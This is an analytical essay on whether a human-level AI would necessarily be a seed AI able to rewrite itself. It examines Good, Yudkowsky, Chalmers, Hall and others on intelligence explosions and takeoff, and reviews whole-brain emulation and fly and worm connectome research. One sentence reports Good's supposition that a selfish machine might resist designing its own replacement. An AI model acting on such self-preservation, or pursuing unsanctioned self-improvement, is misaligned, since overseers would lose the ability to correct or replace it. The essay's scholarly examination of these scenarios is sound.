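# Is a human-equivalent AI necessarily a seed AI? General intelligence and the ability to reprogram oneself

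## What is a seed AI, and how does it differ from a human-equivalent AI?

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that can repeatedly improve its own design, using each improved version to make the next. A human-equivalent AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do the intellectual work humans can do. Seed AI is therefore defined by what a system can do to itself, while human-equivalent AI is defined by a level of ability. Neither definition implies the other, but much writing about the future of AI assumes that a human-equivalent AI would also be a seed AI. The reasoning is that once a machine matches its makers, it can take over the work of building machines, and each improvement then helps produce the next.

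The meaning of "human-equivalent" also depends on which humans are the standard. An AI equal to an average adult could hold a job and learn a trade, but would probably understand an AI laboratory's code as poorly as most adults do. An AI equal to the best human experts in every field would, by definition, match the best AI designers. A claim about human-equivalent AI can be true of one and false of the other, so writers need to specify which standard they mean.

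### Good's argument

The step from clever machines to self-improving ones goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form, and the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats it as the basic case for an "intelligence explosion". It runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
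2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than humans can, and so better machines than itself, since humans designed it.
4. Those machines design better ones in turn, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good's argument depends on the second half of step 3, which he doesn't state. The machine is the best that human designers have built so far, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. Step 4 also assumes that a more intelligent machine is a proportionately better designer. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that Chalmers's version of the proof assumes this "proportionality thesis".

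Good's machine starts out far above every human, but a human-equivalent AI would lack the surplus ability in step 3. A machine that merely equals its makers at design adds one more designer of the same ability. The makers may well improve on their design next year, and then so may the machine, but it would need their skills, tools and time. Nothing in the definition makes it better than they are. The makers are also a group of specialists with decades of published work behind them, whereas "human-equivalent" may mean equivalent to an average person. The step at issue is therefore the claim that a machine as clever as its makers can improve on their design.

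Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), imagines engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a "baby Newton". They educate it, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. The machine's intelligence does not give it knowledge of its own workings, so somebody who already has that knowledge must teach it. By 1965 Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought his own theory of the brain would only partly explain its behaviour.

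Later writers turned Good's argument about superhuman designers into one about human-level minds that rewrite themselves. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define the intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) credits Good with the proposal that machines would become smart enough to make themselves smarter, but in 1965 Good wrote about machines designing better machines.

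The rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level is now called takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, while a slow one lasts years or decades. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the likely speed in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is the nickname for a fast takeoff.

### A narrow and a broad sense of "seed AI"

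In a November 1999 mailing-list message headed *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the term "seed AI" as his invention and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. Such an AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses its new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology. Two days later, Yudkowsky added that he had published the term more than eight months earlier.

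Three years later, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gave a fuller account, defining a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is improvement in which each gain makes the next easier to find. The word "designed" means that being a seed AI depends on how engineers built the system as well as on what it can do. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to begin as a "complete but imbecilic mind", with all the necessary parts present in primitive form. At first it would improve only small pieces of itself, using simple measures that the programmers supplied, and for a long time the programmers would do nearly all the real work. He also argued that self-improvement does not avoid the problem of building intelligence, since a system with no intelligence has none to apply to its own design.

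In this narrow sense, a seed AI is an AI built to rewrite its own program and so raise its own intelligence, possibly from a low start. *Seed AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the web forum LessWrong last edited in September 2021, similarly defines it as an AGI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention, beginning with minimal intelligence. Since this AGI begins with minimal intelligence, "general" must refer to the breadth of its design rather than the level it has reached, which is one more reason to keep "AGI" and "seed AI" apart.

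The entry's older wordings are looser and more useful for this question. The first version of *Seed AI*, the page Trenor created, describes a seed AI as a program that acts as the starting point for a recursively self-improving AGI. This is close to the broad sense, in which a seed AI is any AI that can start a runaway series of improvements, by any route. A system that never changed its own code but trained a better system, which then trained an even better one, would be a seed AI in the broad sense but not in the narrow one.

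A later version, since deleted, contrasted seed AI with attempts to build a human-equivalent mind directly. Its examples were IBM's question-answering system Watson and Cycorp's knowledge base Cyc, both of which improved only when human programmers changed their code. The examples are poor, since neither system came anywhere near human equivalence, but the contrast is real. On this view, a powerful AI could either grow from a small self-improver or be built whole, and a human-equivalent AI that was built whole would not be a seed AI. Another version acknowledged that any sufficiently intelligent being could work out how to improve itself recursively, but added that some architectures, including neural networks, might make this much harder. Most of the dispute is about these two claims, and the second matters in practice because today's leading AI systems run on neural networks.

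The answer therefore depends partly on which sense of "seed AI" is meant. In the narrow sense, a human-equivalent AI need not be a seed AI, because its builders may have built it for some other purpose. In the broad sense, the question is still open and concerns what such a system could go on to do.

The clearest example of a mind with no provision for self-modification is an upload, or whole brain emulation, a software copy of a particular human brain detailed enough to think and behave as the original would. One proposed method freezes a brain, examines it layer by layer, records the neurons and their connections, and loads the record into a program that simulates neurons. No upload exists. If one did, it would be human-equivalent by construction, matching the person whose brain was copied, and its makers could have produced it by careful copying without knowing why the brain works. The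 magazine The New Atlantis reported a talk in which Chalmers concluded that going beyond human level takes what he called an extendible method, one that keeps working past human level, and that brain emulation is not such a method.

### Learning, self-modification and successor-building

People improve themselves, and so do many programs. For example, a chess program might score a position by adding up weighted features such as material and king safety. After each game, a routine that the programmers wrote adjusts the weights slightly towards whatever won. The program learns and its play gets better, but the routine itself stays as the programmers wrote it.

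Now suppose the program could inspect its own search code, find that it wastes time on hopeless lines, write a better rule for discarding them, and keep running with the new rule. This is self-modification, in which a running system changes its own code, its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what a neural network does) or, in an upload's case, its brain model. Learning may alter weights too, but through a fixed procedure, whereas in self-modification the system itself works out which change to make. Finally, in successor-building, the program leaves itself unchanged and writes or trains a different, stronger chess engine.

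Skill at chess doesn't help with either of the last two. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not write any of its own code. A general intelligence has an advantage because it might learn to program, among many other things, but it still has to learn how.

Yudkowsky makes a related distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. In the weak kind, an improver of constant ability works on a growing store of material. His example is human culture, where knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so the store grows faster and faster while human brains stay much the same. In the strong kind, improvements to the store directly increase the improver's intelligence. One old LessWrong wording overstated the human limit by saying that we cannot increase our ability to learn. Literacy and mathematics do increase it, though people have not managed to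 change the underlying brain.

The line between modifying oneself and building a successor is less clear than the chess example suggests. Yampolskiy observes that after several rounds of recursive improvement, most of a program's original code may be gone. It is then unclear what "self" refers to, and the system could just as well be described as creating a different system with the same goals. The distinction still has some practical importance. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

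### Four requirements for reprogramming oneself

To rewrite itself effectively, a system would need write access, legibility, design skill and a way to test changes. This grouping is the report's own, though each item has precedents in Good and Yudkowsky.

Write access is the ability to change the code, weights or brain model that produces one's own thinking. Humans have almost none. We can think, as Yudkowsky puts it, "thoughts about thoughts, but not thoughts about individual neurons", and we cannot directly adjust the neurons either. Software is easier to edit than a brain, but a program does not automatically have permission to alter the files it runs from. Yudkowsky assumes physical access to the code in his stages of self-improvement.

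A system is legible to the extent that someone can understand its design well enough to predict what a change will do. Yudkowsky's paper describes several levels of this understanding in an AI. At the lowest level, the AI can transform code without affecting the algorithm, as an optimizing compiler does when it makes a program run faster. At the next, it understands what a piece of code is for, so it can see what two different implementations of the same data structure have in common. At a higher level, it can trace the usefulness of a thought to the algorithm that produced it. At the highest, it can connect an abstract understanding of intelligence to its own cognition, and its cognition to its source code. How well any reader can understand a system also depends on the design, and a tidy program with comments is easier to understand than a tangle of a hundred trillion synapses.

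A system could have both of these and still lack design skill, the ability to think of changes that are improvements. Yudkowsky separates this skill from the capacity to invent. An AI that can devise new algorithms for itself may devise worse ones than its programmers would. Whether it outdoes them depends on their relative competence and on how much effort each puts in.

A seed AI also needs a way to tell whether a change to its code is an improvement. In July 1999, in a thread headed *Re: Seed AI*, a correspondent told Yudkowsky that optimizing your code to be better at optimizing your code is circular, and that the standard of "better" must come from outside. Yudkowsky replied that the task breaks up into many subproblems, and that performance on those supplies the standard. This seems right for parts with a clear job, such as a search routine that one can time, but it is less convincing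 for a whole mind. Yampolskiy notes that in general-purpose software a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to say that the new version is an improvement. A mind that edits itself has the further problem that the edited mind may be the one judging whether it has improved.

A surplus of one requirement can make up for a lack of another, but this takes more time or computation. Evolution produced human brains without any understanding or design skill, through random changes and selection over an immense time. In principle, a program could likewise search every possible piece of code up to a given length for one that is provably better. Yampolskiy describes this approach as certain to find an improvement if one exists, but computationally infeasible in practice. Legibility and design skill reduce the search to a size that a real system could handle.

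### Generality without self-improvement, and the reverse

It is easy to find cases in which a system has general intelligence or the ability to improve its own design, but not both.

| | Cannot improve its own design | Can improve its own design |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow ability** | Deep Blue, which played chess and did nothing else | A compiler that optimizes its own source code; Eurisko, a program whose heuristics rewrote other heuristics |
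| **General ability, average human or above** | A human being; an upload that cannot understand or edit its own brain model | A baby Newton who has learned its own construction and can act on the knowledge |

Yudkowsky tracks an AI's overall intelligence on one scale. He uses separate scales for its understanding of code, how far its improvements lead to further improvements, and how much of the work it does compared with its programmers. He suggests that a mind with a built-in sense for code, as humans have a built-in sense of sight, might program better than people while its general intelligence was still fairly primitive.

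The top right cell is weaker evidence than the other off-diagonal cell, because its narrow self-improvers improve themselves only a little. Yampolskiy imagines a compiler that makes itself perhaps 20 per cent faster on the first pass and 3 per cent faster on the second, and stops improving a few passes later. Yudkowsky expected true recursive self-improvement to appear only after an AI had acquired considerable general intelligence. So the top right cell shows that a system can improve itself without being general, but it gives no example of a narrow system setting off a takeoff.

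The bottom left cell has the opposite weakness. Billions of humans prove that general intelligence can exist without the ability to rewrite itself, but humans lack write access, the first requirement, and a human-equivalent AI might have it. If a human-level mind had an editable copy of itself, the case against its being a seed AI would rest on legibility, testing and design skill. Of these, only design skill might follow by definition, if the standard for "human-equivalent" is high enough.

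## Does human-level intelligence include the skill of designing AI?

Some writers think that every human-equivalent AI must have design skill, simply because of what "human-equivalent" means. Their argument has three steps:

1. A human-equivalent AI can do any intellectual work that humans can do.
2. Humans design AI systems.
3. A human-equivalent AI can therefore design AI systems.

If the argument works, it applies to every human-equivalent AI, whatever its makers built it for. Such an AI could design AI and so build a successor, which may be all that a seed AI in the broad sense needs to begin. The argument would not show that the AI could edit itself, because that also requires write access and legibility. Its weak point is that "humans" may refer to different people in the two steps. Step 2 is true because a few specialists design AI systems, but people who accept step 1 are often thinking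 of ordinary adults.

### Loosemore and Goertzel's prerequisite

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) give a full version of the argument to defend Good's prediction. They say the "one absolute prerequisite" for an intelligence explosion is that an AGI must become smart enough to understand its own design. They think the label "AGI" already implies this, because an AGI by definition has all the forms of intelligence that humans have, and by the time anyone has built one, at least some humans will understand how to design it.

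They then partly retract this, because humans differ in skill and knowledge, and perhaps not everyone can think analytically and imaginatively about improving an intelligent system. An AGI that met only the bare minimum, clever enough to be "a general household factotum", might be unable to work in an AGI laboratory. In that case, it would not set off an intelligence explosion, because progress would still depend on how deeply and quickly humans can think.

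Loosemore and Goertzel deal with this exception through their choice of name. They write that their system could be called a "seed AGI", but they prefer "self-understanding, human-level AGI", which they shorten to "the first real AGI" or "the first AGI". On this usage, a proper AGI must compete with the best human intellectual achievements, and the explosion begins when a well-qualified AGI starts working at an AGI laboratory.

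Defining "AGI" as a system that understands AGI design makes it trivially true that every AGI does so. A household factotum that can do whatever an ordinary adult can do would just need another name. The original question was whether the first AI to match ordinary people would also match AI researchers, and if not, how long the gap would last. Loosemore and Goertzel openly set aside the question of when anyone could build a self-understanding AGI. The rest of their essay, which answers a list of possible bottlenecks from the futurist Anders Sandberg, concerns only what happens once one exists. If "AGI" is read in its everyday sense, their conclusion that AGI leads to an explosion loses the condition that made it plausible, which is that the system understands AGI design.

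The prerequisite itself is also open to doubt. The futurist Peter Bishop questioned whether makers must understand what they make, in a reply to the 2012 book-chapter version of Loosemore and Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. He argued that humans do not understand their own design and might build an AGI on a different one, such as a massively parallel neural network whose judgements nobody can explain. Such an AGI would not need to understand itself any more than its makers did.

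Bishop's objection is right about one kind of understanding. Engineers who train a neural network understand its architecture, data and training procedure much better than they understand the resulting network. An AI that merely equalled them might improve all three and train a better successor while having little idea how to revise its own weights. Chalmers similarly rejects Igor Aleksander's claim that designing a greater-than-human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge. He argues that machine learning and artificial evolution could reach intelligence by a route quite unlike ours, and that the makers of an upload could work out the theory afterwards by experimenting on the upload. So self-understanding seems necessary for a seed AI in the narrow sense but not in the broad sense.

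### Which humans?

The argument from definition gives a different answer for each standard of human equivalence.

| Standard | What the AI can do | Does skill at designing AI follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The average human | Whatever a typical adult can do | No, because typical adults cannot design AI |
| Some human | Whatever one particular person can do | Only if that person can design AI |
| Every human expert | Each kind of intellectual work, as well as the best people at it | Yes, by definition |

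*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) illustrates the first row with a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize a phone number, and it fails at both. The makers answer that most people would fail too. Yampolskiy also points out that very few people can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics, and the same is presumably true of AI research.

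He draws a stronger conclusion than the example requires. By "AGI" he means a system that can learn anything that any agent can learn. No human meets that standard, so an AGI in this sense is already superintelligent, and the dispute about takeoff speed "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". This takes Loosemore and Goertzel's argument from definition further. If the definition is demanding enough, a system must complete the takeoff before it counts as an AGI, but the definition doesn't determine how long the takeoff lasts.

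Recent attempts to measure progress toward AGI mostly use a much lower standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and checks for them with the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary education. Meeting either standard would not show that a system could do AI research, since hardly any of these adults could.

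Other scales are less clear about whether they include skill at designing AI. Morris and colleagues grade AI systems by percentile, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their levels. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. If "skilled" means skilled at the task, even a competent AGI would match the median AI engineer at AI engineering, but if it means having some skill or other, a competent AGI might know nothing about AI engineering.

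It is simpler to specify the job an AI must be able to do than to ask whether it is "human-equivalent." *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews with leading researchers, suggests that the critical milestone may come when AI systems can do the work of today's AI researchers. This standard directly describes the ability needed to build a successor, but leaves open whether a system with that ability would be human-equivalent in any other respect.

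### Chalmers's levels

Chalmers keeps apart several levels of ability that the argument from definition runs together. In his notation, "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument for an intelligence explosion then has three premises:

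1. *Equivalence*: there will be AI before long.
2. *Extension*: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. *Amplification*: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only if there are no defeaters, Chalmers's term for disasters, shortages, unwillingness or anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

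Good's reasoning supports only the third premise. Suppose human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence and can build a machine that scores 110. If design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, that machine can build one that scores 121, which can build one that scores 133, and the 49th machine in the series scores more than 100 times the human level. But if the best machine the designers can build scores 100, and equal intelligence brings equal design skill, then the best machine it can build also scores 100, and so does every later machine in the series.

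To improve, the flat series needs a designer that can make something better than itself. Chalmers includes this requirement in his formal version of the argument. He calls a capacity "self-amplifying" only if whoever has it can create a system with more of it, and if each increase in the capacity brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create such systems. An AI that equals its makers meets the first condition only if they could already have built something better than themselves.

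The extension premise supplies the missing step. Chalmers defends it separately, arguing that people can usually improve a method that has already produced an AI. On that argument, human engineers could take the step from AI to AI+, and the human-level AI would not need to design anything. Chalmers could therefore accept that the first human-equivalent AI is not a seed AI and still predict superintelligence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that a small extension is enough, because he uses the premise only to get from AI to AI+.

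Because some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, Chalmers also restates the argument without relying on that concept. This version requires a self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability, and a second capacity that we care about and that increases along with the first. In principle, a system far below human level overall could start the process if it had enough of the first capacity. Chalmers adds that humans are the clearest example of a system that can amplify intelligence, and that it isn't obvious whether anything less intelligent could do so.

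One of Chalmers's examples counts against the argument from definition. To show that small gains in design capacity can have large effects, he compares what Alan Turing and an average human design, and says the difference is between "a computer and nothing of importance". If so, an AI with the design capacity of an average human would also design nothing of importance, though it would count as AI on his scale.

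A teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher, taught by us, who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers answers that we may not know how to teach a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better. The definition of a superteacher doesn't settle these factual questions about teaching, and the definition of a human-equivalent AI doesn't settle the corresponding questions about AI design.

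### Hall on building one's equal

Even if a human-equivalent AI has the skill to build another, Good's argument still assumes that machines can repeat the design step and improve each time, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Hall (2007) asks whether they could in *Self-improving AI*. He grants that humans may in time create an artificial intellect equal to their own, which could then create another at the same level. But it does not follow that either could improve itself without limit.

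Hall calls the missing property "universality", meaning a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He asks whether such a level exists and whether humans have reached it.

The arguments against universality are based mostly on learners that failed. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they try, and humans may have a similar but somewhat higher limit. Learning programs had also fallen short in half a century of AI research. Those that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, and the more general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. The programs that came closest, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, seemed to work well but then stopped making progress. Another argument concerns inductive bias, the built-in leanings that let a learner draw conclusions from limited experience.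 A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows what the learner can learn, so any learner quick enough to be useful would be limited in scope.

On the other side, Hall cites a mathematical ideal of prediction, due to Ray Solomonoff, that finds every regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can run it, but it seems possible to approximate it ever more closely. Evolution is a more concrete example. It searches and builds much as AM did, and by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life, because each new structure enlarges the space it has to search. Since it didn't stall, something must keep the search manageable as complexity grows, and software might be able to use the same mechanism. Hall also thinks the gap between humans and their relatives is too large to be a matter of degree. Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent larger than ours, but their technology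 stayed much the same for 100,000 years.

Hall is most persuaded by the example of the scientific community. Individual scientists forget, age and die, but science as a whole keeps learning, sometimes overturns its own assumptions, and shows no upper bound. He reasons that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the scientific community, and that machine would be universal. Hall accepts universality on this basis, but his argument shows it, at best, for a group. The fact that science has shown no upper bound so far also doesn't prove that it has none. Still, this is better evidence than the case against universality, which relies on the failures of animals and programs that may have been below the threshold.

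### A faster mind or a better one

Hall distinguishes speed from ability. He expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware of the same price would run the same software 1,000 times as fast as a human thinks. Such an AI would read a book in a second, finish a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. This speed leaves open whether it would also improve itself.

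Hall suspects that whether an AI can improve itself depends on how intelligent it is at the start. He writes that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, which fits the fact that roughly 1 per cent of people become scientists or engineers. The average human mind may therefore fall just below universality. He asks whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 "would simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself in an exponential takeoff. His numbers could not support a firmer claim. The figure of 140 comes from a website about IQ scores, and he concedes that the tests measure skills that correlate with innovation rather than innovation itself. The share of people who become scientists must also depend on schooling and the number of jobs available.

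A better version of the argument from definition would replace "can do" with "can learn to do". An average adult cannot design an AI today, but AI designers were once beginners too. Hall estimates that becoming really expert in a field takes about a decade, which an AI running at 1,000 times human speed would get through in less than four days. If ordinary people fail to become AI designers only because they lack the time and training, then even an AI of average human intelligence would soon become one if run fast enough. But if many of them reach a limit to what they can learn, extra speed would only bring such an AI to that limit sooner. Hall reports evidence both ways. Many people feel no set limit to what they could learn, given enough time, but plenty "hit a wall" with mathematics or programming. The question is open because nobody has observed what an ordinary person could learn in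 a thousand years of study, but I give more weight to the cases where people hit a wall than to the feeling of having no limit.

### One researcher or a community

Hall's second condition is that the research-level AIs must form a community, because of inductive bias. Each person's experience pushes them towards certain kinds of answer, so an individual might settle into a wrong view and stay there, even with unlimited time. A community contains people with different biases, some of which will suit the problem. Hall's example is Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. Hall concludes that self-improvement can't build on itself without limit until human-level AIs reach the level of research scientists and form a community, so any takeoff will be slower than people might otherwise imagine.

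The argument from definition is also ambiguous because "humans design AI systems" is true of humans working together but may not be true of one person working alone. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), observes that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence, and infers that a single human cannot do so in one lifetime. The inference is shaky, since very few of those people have tried, and the same reasoning would imply that nobody can design an airliner. Even so, an AI that matched any one expert could still be less capable than a team.

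The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that the distinction matters little, because a hundred agents have the same practical consequences as a single agency if they behave in a coherent, goal-directed way. That seems right once the hundred agents exist, and Loosemore and Goertzel explain how they might come to exist. Humans have to train each new expert from scratch, but the owners of one expert AGI could copy it any number of times and have a community of experts at once. Hall, however, thinks a community succeeds because its members differ, and identical copies begin with identical biases. The copies would need different training or experience before they could correct one another in the way he describes.

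In a later essay, Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, Hall distinguishes a person's IQ, which is fairly stable through life, from scientific knowledge, which grows. He expects a self-improving AI to resemble a faster scientific community, following the same curve of progress that humans would have followed, but sooner. He argues that anyone who disagrees must believe humans could write a program that no arrangement of humans, however fast, could simulate. This doesn't follow, because people carrying out a program's instructions by hand could simulate a mind that none of them understood. Chalmers, answering a different objection, notes that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to a single class of computation, so the ability to simulate a mind is little evidence of the simulator's intelligence.

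### The order in which skills arrive

Hall thought that a properly structured AI would probably program better than a human of otherwise similar ability. Loosemore and Goertzel later gave as a reason that an AI could connect directly to the tools that run and check code. But automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI when Hall was writing, so Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Coding ability in fact came early. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

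Hall's forecast assumed that general competence would come before technical skill, but tests of recent systems suggest a less orderly pattern. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) found AI systems narrower overall than well-educated people but far better at some specific tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls the same profile "jagged", with high proficiency in fields that depend on knowledge and critical deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. If human equivalence requires parity across the whole profile, a system with a poor memory is not human-equivalent even if it programs better than most programmers. So although a household factotum could count as human-equivalent without any skill in designing AI, another AI could acquire much of that skill before it counted as human-equivalent.

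## Could an uploaded human rewrite its own mind?

Uploads are a useful test case because they make clear which human is the standard. If the makers scan a leading AI researcher, the upload has that researcher's design skill from the start. It would also exist as data that anyone with the right permissions could edit. That leaves legibility and testing as the doubtful requirements. The design skill might not fully carry over either, because the researcher learned to design AI systems, and the upload would have to improve a simulated brain, which nobody designed.

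### Copying a brain without understanding it

The standard account of how to make an upload is Sandberg and Bostrom's technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Technicians slice and image a preserved brain. Software then traces the cells, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and estimates the numbers that a simulation needs. Finally, a computer simulates the brain, along with a body and perhaps surroundings.

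To run the simulation, the computer stores the current state of every component and local rules for how that state changes from one moment to the next. It applies the rules, stores the new states and repeats the process. A programmer could write the rule for a neuron without knowing whether the neuron helps the person recognize faces or do algebra.

Sandberg and Bostrom describe this as a difference between two kinds of knowledge. Detail knowledge covers how a piece of the brain is organized and responds to signals, while functional understanding covers why it is organized that way. They think researchers could learn everything about the parts and their interactions "without gaining an insight into how these produce (say) consciousness or intelligence".

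Sandberg and Bostrom accept that the makers of an emulation would need some understanding of the brain. Researchers need theories to decide which data are relevant, and they need some grasp of higher-level behaviour to check whether the simulation is working. How much they need to understand depends on the simulation's level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract modules at the top to quantum interactions at the bottom. A model near the top needs relatively little computing power, but its makers must know what each part of the brain computes. Further down, the makers need less understanding but far more computing power. Workshop participants roughly agreed that emulation would succeed somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside cells.

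The level of detail at which the brain is copied affects how easily an upload could be understood. If the makers copied neurons one by one, they would be able to explain neurons but not thoughts. If they replaced whole networks with simpler modules that did the same job, they would first have had to work out what each network did, and the upload could use that knowledge from the start. Both approaches assume that there is some level below which modellers can ignore finer detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. They concede that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

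In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes a gradual method that might need even less theory. A tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate its behaviour, replaces it and moves on to the next, until no biological neurons remain. The robot needs to predict only one cell at a time.

An upload would have two layers. The lower one is the emulator, an ordinary program that engineers wrote and presumably documented. An uploaded programmer could read it and make it run faster, which would speed up the mind without changing how it thinks. The upper layer is the brain model, which has no documentation. Given permission, the upload could change the strength of any synapse by typing in a new number, but it would have very little idea which synapses to change.

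### What a brain map leaves out

Researchers have not yet been able to test this on a finished emulation of even a very small brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists mapped its wiring decades ago. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that models based on this map now reproduce specific behaviours of the worm, but these models are still far from a complete emulation.

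A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which others and at how many points. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, notes that the map does not show the strength of the signal at each contact or how the contact changes with learning. It also omits the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Two worms with the same map could therefore behave differently.

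Work on the fruit fly shows how researchers fill such gaps. In 2024 the FlyWire project completed a map of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley then turned the map into a running model. Each model neuron adds up its incoming current, some of which leaks away, then fires and resets when the total reaches a threshold. The model takes its connections from the map and uses the number of contacts between two neurons as an estimate of the connection's strength. Another program predicted from images of the brain which chemical each synapse uses. The group gave every neuron the same value for properties such as the firing threshold, because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

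The model still made useful predictions. When the researchers activated its simulated sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread over several steps to a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. A real fly extends its proboscis when it touches something sweet. The model also predicted which intermediate neurons would take part. When the researchers activated those neurons in living flies, some predictions held and others failed. This modestly supports Sandberg and Bostrom, since the model produced a realistic response from the wiring and a simple rule, without anyone programming in a theory of how flies decide to eat.

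In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a fly-brain model to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In its video the virtual fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and feeds. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from Shiu's 2024 paper, and Eon had not yet released the new link between brain and body, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of the behaviour came from the fly's wiring and how much from the engineering around it.

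The maps are improving quickly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, and called it the largest brain map to date. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm map and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that a full map of the mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion for human proofreading alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by the project lead of the 2025 report, now estimates about five years and $100 million, because of new ways to enlarge tissue, colour individual neurons and correct tracing errors automatically. The essay also suggests that a human brain could run on a computer within the next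 few decades, though not in the next few years.

Recording and modelling have further to go. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured every spike from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Researchers rarely have a wiring map and activity recordings from the same individual, and even good recordings often fit many different settings of a model. Computing power is less of an obstacle. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that the Allen Institute and Japanese partners have used the Fugaku supercomputer to run a model of an entire mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. But they built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it represents mouse cortex in general, not the cortex of a particular mouse.

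Some projects that sound like uploading may have little to do with it. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a "digital twin" of the human brain that scientists plan to train on five years of new data. This twin could turn out to be a simulation. Changing such a model's weights would mean editing a neural network that imitates a brain, which is a different problem from editing the brain.

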